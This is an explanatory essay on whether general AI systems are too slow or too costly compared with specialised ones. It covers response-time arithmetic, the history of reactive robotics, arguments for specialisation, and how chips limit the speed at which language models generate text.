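# Is general AI too slow to be practical? How response time trades against capability

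## What would it mean for a general AI system to be too slow?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. People disagree about whether one exists yet. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that AGI had arrived and left users to judge (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Two Australian specialists, Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson, disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A separate objection is that a general system, even if capable, would answer so slowly or cost so much that systems built for a single job would beat it wherever the two compete.

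A specialised system does one task or a narrow family of tasks. The standard example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies it as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", meaning that it plays at the level of the top one percent of skilled people and does nothing else. A reactive system maps what it senses to an action immediately, without extended reasoning. A thermostat is reactive, and so is a car's anti-lock controller, which reads the speed of each wheel and eases the brake when a wheel locks. A specialised system need not be reactive. AlphaGo is fairly slow because it searches through many possible continuations before it places a stone.

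Most of the current argument is about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. If you ask an ordinary chat model which of two trains will get you to a meeting on time, it starts answering immediately. A reasoning model first writes out the departure times, the change of platform and the walk at the other end, and perhaps checks them, before it replies. Developers often let customers choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five settings of reasoning effort, from low to max.

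These models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word ("unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able"). They usually produce one token after another, so a longer chain of reasoning means a longer wait. Latency is the time between a request, or an event, and the system's response. Throughput is a machine's total output per second across everyone it serves. If a server writes 50 tokens a second for each of 200 users, its throughput is 10,000 tokens a second, but a user who needs a 500-token reply still waits ten seconds. Adding a second server would double the throughput without shortening that wait.

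### The arithmetic of a response

A simple sum gives the time a language model takes to finish an answer:

response time = time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second

The first term covers the trip across the network, any queue, and the time the model takes to read the request. Suppose that takes 1 second, and the model then writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of answer at 100 tokens a second. The total is 1 + 3,200/100, or 33 seconds. If the service hides the reasoning, as many do, the user sees nothing for the first 31 seconds.

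That blank space has its own name in the trade. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in its *Benchmarking Methodology*, separates time to first token, which a reasoning model can satisfy by emitting the first word of its private working, from time to first answer token, which includes the reasoning. Only the second tells a customer how long the wait will be. Until November 2026 the company estimated it from average reasoning tokens and output speed, much as in the sum above; it now times each request directly, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. (The same revision changed "output speed" to cover the whole request, including the initial delay. Anyone who puts the new figure into the formula should drop the first term, or they will count that delay twice.)

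GPT-6 Astra takes longer at higher effort settings mainly because it generates more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the first answer token arrives after about 3 seconds at low effort, 37 seconds at high and 200 seconds at max, while generation speed stays between 45 and 49 tokens a second at every setting. To complete Artificial Analysis' full set of test tasks, the model generated 10.3 million tokens at low effort and 54.3 million at max, and the estimated time per task rose from 3.1 minutes to 19.2. A task takes much longer than the wait for one answer because it can involve many requests. The estimate divides tokens by speed, so it leaves out the time that tools such as a web browser take to run, and a real job would take longer.

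Two equally capable models can therefore differ a good deal in how long they take. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index, both at max effort, but Astra used about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable about 78,000. At 50 tokens a second, Astra would take 9 minutes per task and Fable 26. Response time also depends on how fast a model writes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode about 2.5 times quicker. That mode would cut the worked example from about a minute to about 25 seconds.

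### Three different complaints

People who call a 33-second response too slow may mean that it arrives after a deadline, that the wait annoys someone or leaves them idle, or that the computation costs more than the answer is worth. They often don't distinguish these claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The deadline complaint is the harshest, because a late answer is worthless however good it is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a self-driving car, which must identify hazards quickly. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. It travels more than 900 metres in 33 seconds, and about 85 metres in the 3 seconds that GPT-6 Astra needs at its lowest effort. With either delay, the car would hit a pedestrian even if the system cost almost nothing to run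 and the passenger didn't mind waiting.

When there is no deadline to miss, a slow system still uses up a person's time or goodwill, and the loss grows gradually with the wait. Burnell and colleagues compare two systems that can both repair a bug in a program or reserve a plane ticket. If the first needs a minute and the second six hours, people will probably get far more use out of the first. How much the wait hurts depends largely on what the person does meanwhile. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A 40-minute wait is dreadful for someone who sits and watches, but hardly matters to someone who hands over the job and goes to a meeting. A voice assistant that pauses for most of a second before each reply may be more irritating than either, even though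 it misses no deadline and wastes little time.

Cost is a separate matter. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the 3,200 tokens in the worked example cost 16 cents. That is little for a question one would otherwise take to a lawyer, but a robot that needed ten such answers every second to place its feet would cost $5,760 an hour. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Brockman's argument that customers want "the price per task" rather than the price per token, since an expensive model that succeeds at once can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries. He has a product to sell, but the point is sound. By Artificial Analysis' figures, GPT-6 Astra costs $1.42 per test task at low effort and $6.24 at max effort. Whether either price is too high depends on what the finished task is worth.

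Lowering the cost of a system can also make the deadline problem worse. A provider that handles many requests together on one machine gets more tokens from it and can charge less for each, but every user waits longer. Artificial Analysis forbids providers to run its test requests in smaller batches than ordinary traffic, because that would make them look faster than their customers will find them. A system that thinks overnight at a discount may be excellent value to a chemist, but it can't help a driver who needs an answer immediately.

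### How fast different tasks need a response

In July 2025 Eric Jang, who worked on humanoid robots at 1X, compared intelligence to the electromagnetic spectrum, with decisions made at many frequencies and chat assistants occupying a narrow band. In *Ultra Instinct* (2025) he called chat assistants "1-2hz intelligence", because they took roughly half a second to a second to begin a reply and so could react about once or twice a second. People in conversation switch 5 to 10 times a second by his estimate, and they decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about 10 times a second.

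The table lists some of his figures alongside figures for other tasks. The entries for joints, trading, braking and research are rules of thumb, accurate only to about the nearest power of ten.

| Task | Time available for a response | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading, among the fastest firms | Millionths to thousandths of a second | Rule of thumb |
| Robot joint control | About a thousandth of a second per correction | Rule of thumb |
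| Directing hands, feet and gaze | About 0.1 seconds | Jang |
| Turn-taking in conversation | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | Jang |
| Braking in traffic | About 1 second or less | Rule of thumb; each second costs 28 metres at 100 km/h |
| Customer query by voice | Under 0.5 seconds to feel natural | Jang, who finds delays of 0.5 to 1 second frustrating |
| Fixing a coding bug, booking a flight | No deadline; one minute is much better than six hours | Burnell and colleagues |
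| Research problem | Days to years, usually with no fixed deadline | Rule of thumb |

GPT-6 Astra takes 3 to 200 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. If it has to produce each response itself, it is too slow at any effort setting for every row of the table down to the voice query. It is easily fast enough for the last two rows. The table doesn't show how much of the world's useful work falls in each row.

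Jang based his label on the time to first token, which is a fair measure for a model that starts answering immediately but overstates the speed of a reasoning model. Measured by the first answer token, GPT-6 Astra reacts about once every three seconds at low effort and about once every three minutes at max, well below 1 hertz. A rate in hertz can also hide a delay. A system may issue ten commands a second but base each one on a camera image half a second old, and that delay is what matters for catching a falling cup.

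### In the laboratory or in use

Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. People can disagree, for example, about whether the term covers a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, but takes a week over each and fills a data centre.

A system much slower than the human brain would probably not count as AGI under the earliest known definition. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", as Burnell and colleagues recount. The 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* included self-understanding, varied problems and learning in its definition, but not speed. Recent attempts to make AGI measurable also differ on whether to include speed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of ten equally weighted components of general intelligence, along with others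 such as reasoning and memory, and tests it with simple exercises like naming the colour of an image as quickly as possible. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 3 out of 10 for speed, with full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and zero on all seven tests of reaction, perception and pointing. A score of 100% on the paper's overall scale signifies AGI, so a system that was perfect in everything else but no quicker than GPT-5 would score 93%. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it alongside them.

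Many definitions of general AI require only performance at or above the human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the typical wording specifies neither the set of tests nor the condition for success. A time limit would be part of that condition, so two people can apply the same definition to the slow machine in the data centre and reach opposite conclusions.

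Other definitions of AGI include affordability. A forecasting contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. In their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to require deployment at scale for under $25 an hour. They used "AGI" alone for systems that might be slower, more expensive or scarcer. They gave only a 16% chance that running costs would fall that far by 2043, even if the necessary algorithms existed.

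The software entrepreneur Steve Newman replied that people who forecast AGI should say whether they mean AGI in the lab or in the field (*In The Lab Or In The Field*, 2023). He treated cost, speed and availability as separate problems to solve after the first demonstration. He wrote that a human-level system would be "a laboratory curiosity" at $1,000 an hour and transformative at $1 an hour. Chip performance per dollar was then improving by about 27% a year, and algorithms were doubling in efficiency every nine months. Together, these rates would cut costs tenfold every two years, so the price would fall from $1,000 to $1 an hour in six years.

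At max effort, GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 for a 19.2-minute task, or about $19.50 per hour of running time, which is below the $25 line. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work, across nearly all jobs, with robot bodies for the physical ones. If a person would need a day to do the same task, the model costs far less than $25 per hour of human work. If a person would need five minutes, it costs about three times that much.

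Whether the critics' claim can be true also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must by definition be fast and cheap enough for wide use, then "AGI would be too slow to be practical" contradicts itself, and critics should say instead that AGI will not arrive. The claim is an open question only if AGI is defined by what it can do, regardless of how long it takes or how much it costs.

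## Why have people argued that fast specialised systems would beat general ones?

Decades before language models existed, people argued that general reasoning was too slow to be useful. Robot builders ran into the problem early because their machines had to stand still while planning.

### Robots that planned before they moved

The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey between 1966 and 1972. According to the Computer History Museum, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It drove around a few rooms of blocks and ramps, controlled by large computers over a radio link. After an operator typed in a goal, the computers analysed pictures from Shakey's camera, added the results to a description of the rooms written in formal logic, and ran a planning program called STRIPS to produce a sequence of actions. On a very good day, Hans Moravec wrote in *Shakey the robot* (1998),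 the robot could plan and carry out a block-pushing task "over a period of hours".

Moravec's own machine, the Stanford Cart, was not much quicker. It rolled a metre, stopped, took pictures, and computed for about ten minutes before it rolled again. In 1979 it crossed a room in five hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. Its courses were about 20 metres long, so it averaged about 4 metres an hour.

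The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, used the name sense-model-plan-act for the common pattern in which a robot observes the world, builds an internal model of it, plans inside the model, and only then moves. Brooks complained that these robots ran "excruciatingly slowly", even with the most powerful computers available and in rooms that their makers had simplified for them. The robot Shakey's rooms, for example, had plain, carefully lit walls with dark baseboards so that its vision program could find the corners. Perception and model-building took most of the computing time and planning took relatively little, so the slowness of these early robots is weaker evidence against reasoning than it first appears.

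Brooks proposed leaving out the model. In *Intelligence without Representation*, also from 1991, he described robots built in layers, each connecting sensors to motors by a short path. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower layers ran without waiting for their commands, so the robot would still avoid a chair leg if all the higher layers had stalled.

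He could also point to road vehicles. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle meant to follow a paved road using a camera. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road and planned a path along it, but they gave "ludicrously wrong results". Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then dropped the model. Their programs found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both teams' vehicles drove successfully.

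Faster computers would have solved only some of the Cart's problems. Its computer made about a million calculations a second, a thousandth of what a personal computer could do in 2002. On the newer machine, the ten-minute pause would have lasted 0.6 seconds, and five hours of computing would have taken 18 seconds. The extra speed would also have prevented a failure that Brooks reports, in which runs lasted so long that the sun moved and the shifting shadows confused the Cart's estimate of its own position. But a faster processor alone would not have improved the Cart's barely adequate maps or stopped it from blundering every few tens of metres.

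Brooks had heard for years that faster computers would help, and he doubted it. Search takes exponentially longer as problems grow, and he thought no computer, however fast, could build a complete model of a realistic scene. He also argued that people spend most of their day on routine activity that takes little planning, in a world that changes but is fairly harmless. If he was right, a fast system that never plans could do a lot of useful work.

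Leslie Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, took a milder position. She argued that any intelligent system in an unpredictable environment must respond to changes as they happen, and gave the example of a robot that fails because it follows its plan without checking whether its actions are working. A robot can meet this requirement and still plan. Other researchers soon put a slow planner on top of fast reactive layers, a design many robots still use. Brooks thought this improved performance a little but only postponed reaching the limits of the reasoning part.

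### A reaction for every situation

If planning on the spot takes too long, a designer can try to do all the planning beforehand. Marcel Schoppers proposed a way to do this in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987). An ordinary plan is a single sequence, such as walk to the door, open it, go through. It fails if somebody shuts the door before the robot gets through. A universal plan prescribes a reaction for each situation that might arise, so the robot only has to recognise which situation it is in. If the door shuts, the robot follows the reaction for a closed door and opens it again, with no new planning. In his dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), Schoppers compared such plans to the programs that control industrial processes.

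Matthew Ginsberg, another AI researcher, objected in 1989 that the idea could not scale. Suppose the robot describes its situation with yes-or-no features, such as "the door is open" or "I am holding a cup". Each extra feature doubles the number of possible situations, so *n* features give 2ⁿ situations. The table shows how long a computer would need to work out a reaction to every situation if it could handle a million situations per second.

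| Yes-or-no features | Possible situations | Time to compute every reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | A thousandth of a second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A hundred features is not many. A camera image of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, already has that many, and it shows too little detail to drive a car by.

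Schoppers claimed that a universal plan could represent all the ordinary plans compactly, without storing the table row by row. For example, the rule "if something is close ahead, turn" uses only one of the 100 features, so it sets the action for half the rows at once. Ginsberg's deeper point was that very few tables have short rulebooks, and almost all need a description about as long as the table itself. With 20 features and two possible actions there are 2^1,048,576 different tables, but rulebooks 10,000 bits long can describe at most 2^10,000 of them.

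That calculation treats every table as equally likely, but the tasks people care about are not random tables. Whether to brake depends mostly on a few things, such as the distance to the car ahead and how fast it is closing. The right response to a hostile letter from a tax authority depends on far more, in combinations that nobody listed beforehand. Precomputed reactions therefore work well for braking but badly for tax letters, unless someone finds a compact rule for the letters too. A planner takes time when it has to act, whereas a table takes memory and preparation, and the table can only be as good as its designer's guess about which situations will come up.

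### Specialised machines in the market

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, extended the argument from robots to markets in 2011. He observed that computers had taken over human mental tasks one by one, starting with arithmetic and going on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Machines improved at each task at a tremendous rate, and they do quadrillions of additions for every one that a person does in their head. Intelligence in general had shown no such growth, and a modern economy depends on an extreme division of labour. Even if somebody built a general intelligence, he expected specialised machines to beat it easily in the market. In his version of the argument, speed is one of several ways a specialised machine can be better value.

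The same economy also employs billions of people, whose intelligence is general, and this weakens the argument. A calculator outperforms an accountant at every sum, but accountants still have jobs because someone must decide which sums to do and what to make of the results. If software could do that part, it would compete with people rather than with calculators, and it would use calculators as people do. Szabo's history is good evidence that a general system would delegate its arithmetic to specialised tools, but much weaker evidence about whether people or software would do the delegating.

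In 2022 an entrant to a prize contest for essays on the future of AI bet that a thousand different narrow networks would outperform one general system on a real business or military objective, if both sides had the same data, memory and computing power. The entrant argued that a general system would answer later and use thousands of times more computation, because it sends each query through an enormous network. It would also take longer to train and need more checking, because people can ask it to do so many things. Building a thousand narrow systems used to take far more human work than building one general system, but the entrant thought that software for designing and training networks automatically had removed that disadvantage.

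A critic replied that general systems might be cheaper and more robust. A firm could automate a new job by connecting an existing general model to inexpensive robot hardware and giving it a file of rules, without training a new network. The terms of the bet also favour specialised systems, since the objective is fixed before the contest starts. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the thousand networks together cover 99% of the steps that arise. The chance that they cover all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one job in five stops until someone builds another network or does the missing step by hand.

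It is also hard to say which side would have won. The entrant counted a language model as narrow if its internal settings stayed fixed after release, and reserved "AGI" for a system that keeps adding skills without limit. By that definition, a model that writes software, drafts contracts and operates a computer could count as narrow.

*Does generality pay*, a discussion of the language model GPT-3, asks more neutrally whether a suite of narrow systems or one general system costs less to develop and use, if both perform the same services equally well. A recent forum post, *The case for artificial manifold intelligence*, favours narrow systems. Its writer believes that models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), once tuned for a task, often outperform general models 10 to 100 times their size and cost a fraction as much to train and run. Smaller networks also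 usually answer sooner, so people easily move from the argument about cost to the one about speed.

### Does breadth itself slow a system down?

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) gave the most direct argument that response time trades against capability, although he was arguing against a different mistake. Some people had reasoned that because a chip ticks a billion times a second and a neuron fires at most about a hundred times, an AI would think ten million times faster than a person.

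Erdil worked out what a chip actually does in that time. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, which combine long lists of numbers. The A100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, needs at least 4.5 millionths of a second for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 millionths for one large enough to keep the chip busy. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and they have to happen in order. The minimum time per token is therefore

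200 multiplications × 0.0001 seconds = 0.02 seconds

which allows each user at most 50 tokens a second, however many users the chip serves at once.

In the discussion that followed, Erdil said that a system that does one simple task can have a high serial speed, meaning that it gets quickly through steps that must follow one another. Serial speed tends to fall as systems become broader and handle more complex tasks. A computer multiplies whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. By his estimate, a language model writes about 20 words a second and a fast typist perhaps one, so the model is only 20 times faster. GPT-4 also took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor.

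One reader proposed comparing the speed of two systems on the harder tasks that both can do, and thought language models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people by that measure. Erdil agreed that they were faster at a range of tasks, but he wouldn't call that thinking faster in general. He said the same logic would make a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4, which he considered an unproductive way to use the idea. The reader accepted that a calculator is much faster in this sense.

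Erdil's examples also mix breadth with difficulty. Multiplication is both narrower and easier than writing prose, so the comparison can't show whether breadth or difficulty accounts for the extra time. One of his own cases suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. He wrote that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think, even though the programs did nothing but play chess. (Another commenter doubted that the extra time would have been enough, since human players then also made better use of long thinking time than programs did.) A specialised system can therefore be much slower at a hard task than a general one is at an easy task. Erdil's rule is best taken as a tendency at a given level of hardware and quality, and he did not conclude from it that general AI would be impractical.

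### Recent papers in favour of specialisation

Two recent papers make the broad case against generality, both mainly on grounds other than response time. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method works best on every problem. They argue that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads itself over endlessly many. They add that tasks learned together in one network can interfere with one another, which is called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owes its accuracy to a design and training specific to that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would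 predict protein shapes as accurately.

The theorem has the same weakness as Ginsberg's calculation. It covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern to learn, while real tasks share a good deal of structure. Arithmetic helps with physics, and knowing English helps with nearly every task written in English. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and that a general system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a different part of its network. Many general models already work this way, which makes the second point a large concession.

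One part of their argument concerns time. Planning becomes intractable in the worst case, so a planner that must cope with any environment has no guarantee of finishing soon. A specialised agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the goals and actions it considers. But a general agent can also restrict itself once it knows which problem it faces. They also propose measuring intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new skill, which is different from how quickly it responds, since a system that learns chess in an hour could still take a week over each move.

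In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue for specialised systems on security and engineering grounds that do not depend on response time. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to perform many tasks. Such a system needs a wide mixture of training data, which makes harmful or private material harder to find, and larger models are easier to poison with malicious examples. A specialised module is easier to test and to confine. Their example is SHA-256, a function that computes short fingerprints of files. Its task is narrow enough that experts have studied it thoroughly, and nearly all modern software relies on it. They also cite Adam Smith's pin factory, where splitting the work into 18 operations raised output.

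El-Mhamdi and colleagues also acknowledge an argument for general systems. Stein's paradox, a statistical result, shows that when you estimate three or more separate quantities from noisy data, you can always reduce the expected total error by estimating them together. That supports training one model on everything. But the guarantee covers only the total error, so results on a particular task can still be worse, and they point out that the combined method may need much more computation.

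### The argument in five premises

Put together in its strongest form, the argument from speed runs as follows.

1. A system that handles many kinds of task needs more sequential computation for each response than a specialised system of equal quality.
2. Better chips, engineering and training cannot shrink the resulting delay enough without giving up breadth or quality.
3. In a large share of valuable work, the slower system loses even if its answers are better.
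4. People can foresee the tasks in that work and build good enough specialised systems for them at a tolerable cost.
5. A general system cannot get round its delay by building, calling or directing fast specialised systems.

If all five premises hold, general AI would be too slow to be practical for a large share of valuable work. Erdil's tendency supports premise 1. Brooks argued for premise 3, and his road-following vehicles support premise 4 for one task. The quarrel over universal plans is also about premise 4. Szabo and the 2022 bet rely on premise 4 and more or less assume premise 5. The papers on specialisation support premise 4 indirectly, by showing why a firm might prefer specialists, but the reasons they give are mainly accuracy, security and cost.

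A similar argument can be made about money instead of time, and forecasters who treat low running costs as a condition for AGI rely on something like it.

### General systems that build or call specialised ones

Premise 5 looks like the weakest of the five, because a general system that is slow at a task can write a fast program for it. The relevant time is then the time to build and run the program. Suppose a model takes 33 seconds to classify an invoice by reasoning about it, but can spend 20 minutes writing and testing a program that classifies each invoice in a thousandth of a second. Writing the program is faster overall if there are at least 37 invoices. For a million invoices, the model would need more than a year without the program and about 37 minutes with it, including the 20 minutes spent writing and testing it.

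This only helps if the task repeats and the system has time to prepare. It doesn't help a driver who meets a new hazard and needs a response within a second. Anyone who relies on the program must also trust it to handle invoices unlike those in the test.

Calling existing specialised systems avoids the wait to build new ones. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Eric Drexler (2025) expects AI to develop into systems in which large models specialise in understanding requests and delegate the parts to smaller specialised models. He bases his argument on the computation needed for training. A larger model has more parameters to adjust and also needs roughly proportionally more training text, so the computation rises with the square of the model's size. The computation that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. He estimates that these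 smaller models would deliver 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar.

One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He concedes that specialised models also need expert knowledge and well-chosen training data. He also concedes that choosing among them and passing information between them has often not been worth the effort. He expects AI systems to take over much of this work.

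If Drexler is right, specialised systems will do most of the fast work, as the critics argue, but general systems will still have a role. His figures measure throughput, though, so they don't account for the time that even a thousand fast specialised systems would spend waiting for the general model to choose their tasks.

### When a person directs the tools

Critics often compare a general AI with the specialised tools, and it loses. But somebody has to direct those tools, and at present that is usually a person. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computers, gives the cost of leaving one part of a job slow. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

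overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a person spends one hour of a ten-hour job deciding what to do and checking results, and tools run for the other nine, *p* is 0.9.

| Change | Hours directing | Hours of tool time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Tools 10 times faster | 1 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Tools 100 times faster | 1 | 0.09 | 9.2 |
| Tools 1,000 times faster | 1 | 0.009 | 9.9 |
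| Tools 100 times faster, directing 10 times faster | 0.1 | 0.09 | 53 |

If a person spends one hour of a ten-hour job directing the tools, faster tools can make the job at most ten times faster. As the specialised systems improve, a firm gains more from directing them faster, and directing is the general part of the job. A general AI has to direct the tools well and in less time than a person takes, but it doesn't have to be as fast as the tools.

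The law also applies to slow machines, which partly supports the critics. If the general AI needed four hours to direct the same job, the speed-up with the 100-times-faster tools would fall from 9.2 to 2.4, and the firm would do better to keep the person. Delay is a severe problem in physical control. A robot that consulted GPT-6 Astra at low effort, with its 3-second delay, before each tenth-of-a-second movement would spend 97% of its time waiting. If it consulted the model once every 100 movements, it would wait 3 seconds for every 10 seconds of movement. Premise 5 therefore fails for jobs where the fast parts can run for a while without guidance, but it has some force where every step needs fresh judgement.

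### How much faster general models could run

The remaining reply, to premise 2, comes from *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that the language models of 2025 ran far below the physical limit on speed. He starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. That speed is 30 times Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, so Erdil's limit applied to a particular kind of chip in ordinary use, and different hardware could exceed it.

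Gwern lists ten ways to make models faster. Several would reduce the number of steps. Programming languages could be redesigned so that a model needs fewer tokens to write the same program, the model's private reasoning could be made terser, and several short attempts could run in parallel instead of one long one. Others would speed up each step by merging a network's layers, running chips at higher clock speeds with aggressive cooling, or wiring a finished model permanently into a circuit. The most distant option is computing with light. He wouldn't be surprised if all ten combined cut the 1.5-second task to about 10 milliseconds.

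That is a guess, and nobody has built such a machine. Some of the methods also lose part of what they are meant to preserve. Cutting a model down repeatedly removes some of its ability, which Gwern suggests repairing by running ten copies at once and having another model pick the best answer. A model wired into a circuit can't be updated. But premise 2 is that no combination of methods can shorten the delay enough, and that is hard to maintain with confidence when the list of methods is this long and part of it has already been demonstrated.

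Gwern also grants the critics an important point, that speed and intelligence can substitute for each other in control problems. A crude robot hand can do surprising things if its movements are corrected every millisecond. Being faster than an opponent can also give a disproportionate advantage. A trader who is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades, and a robot with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to your hand as it opens.

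When the fastest system wins, as in high-speed trading, a general system has to be faster than its rivals, and many of the methods that speed it up would speed them up too. A general model that took 10 milliseconds to respond would still lose to a trading circuit that takes one microsecond. A fixed deadline is easier to meet, because the system only has to be fast enough. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would move 28 centimetres during the same 10-millisecond delay.

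## Why do reasoning models take so long to answer, and how far can engineering speed them up?

Premise 2 of the argument from speed was that better chips and software cannot shrink the delay enough. Whether that is right depends on what causes the delay. A language model first reads the whole prompt, then generates its output one token at a time. In a reasoning model, generating the output usually takes far longer than reading the prompt, and the chip spends most of the generation time waiting for data.

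### Reading the prompt

Engineers call the first stage prefill. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. It stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each token of the answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce, finds that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, because the chip can fetch data faster than it can calculate with it.

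Prefill matters mostly for long prompts. In Epoch AI's tests with reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol produced its first token after about 1.3 seconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens and about 17 seconds for one of 850,000. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds at a prompt length of 100,000 tokens but 0.32 seconds at a million. The likely cause of this increase is attention, the operation in which a model relates tokens to one another. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a prompt twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 needed 0.13 seconds per 10,000 tokens at every length, which suggests that Anthropic has replaced much of the standard attention with a method that needs less computation.

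Providers can also keep the KV cache from one request to the next. This helps coding agents, which resend the same long history with a little added at the end each time. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions. The median prompt has 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache would already hold about 99% of it, leaving roughly a thousand new tokens for the model to process.

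### Generating one token at a time

The second stage, decoding, can't work on all its tokens at once, because the model needs token 499 before it can choose token 500. For each token, the chip must run a calculation that uses the model's parameters, also called weights. These take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The on-chip cache of Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor (or GPU), holds about 50 megabytes. The chip therefore has to fetch the weights from separate memory beside it, use each one briefly, and fetch them all again for the next token. That sets a ceiling:

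tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. A model with 40 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token), stored at one byte each, reads 40 gigabytes per token. On a chip with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, each read takes 5 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 200 tokens a second. If it needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits at least 50 seconds.

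Calculation takes hardly any of that time. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 80 billion operations in total. A chip that can do 4 quadrillion operations a second would finish them in 0.02 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

### Sharing a machine among many users

Providers fill that idle time with other people's requests. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for a hundred users almost as easily as for one, so they share the time spent fetching it. But each user also has their own KV cache, which the chip must read for every token. Epoch AI estimates that this cache takes up about 280 megabytes per user for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, when the text is about 8,500 tokens long.

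The table continues the example above and assumes that each user's cache takes 320 megabytes, which adds 0.04 milliseconds per user to every step. It also assumes that all users need the same 40 billion parameters.

| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Wait for 10,000 tokens | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.04 ms | 198 | 198 | 50 s | 84 |
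| 25 | 6 ms | 167 | 4,167 | 60 s | 4 |
| 125 | 10 ms | 100 | 12,500 | 100 s | 1.3 |
| 250 | 15 ms | 67 | 16,667 | 150 s | 1 |

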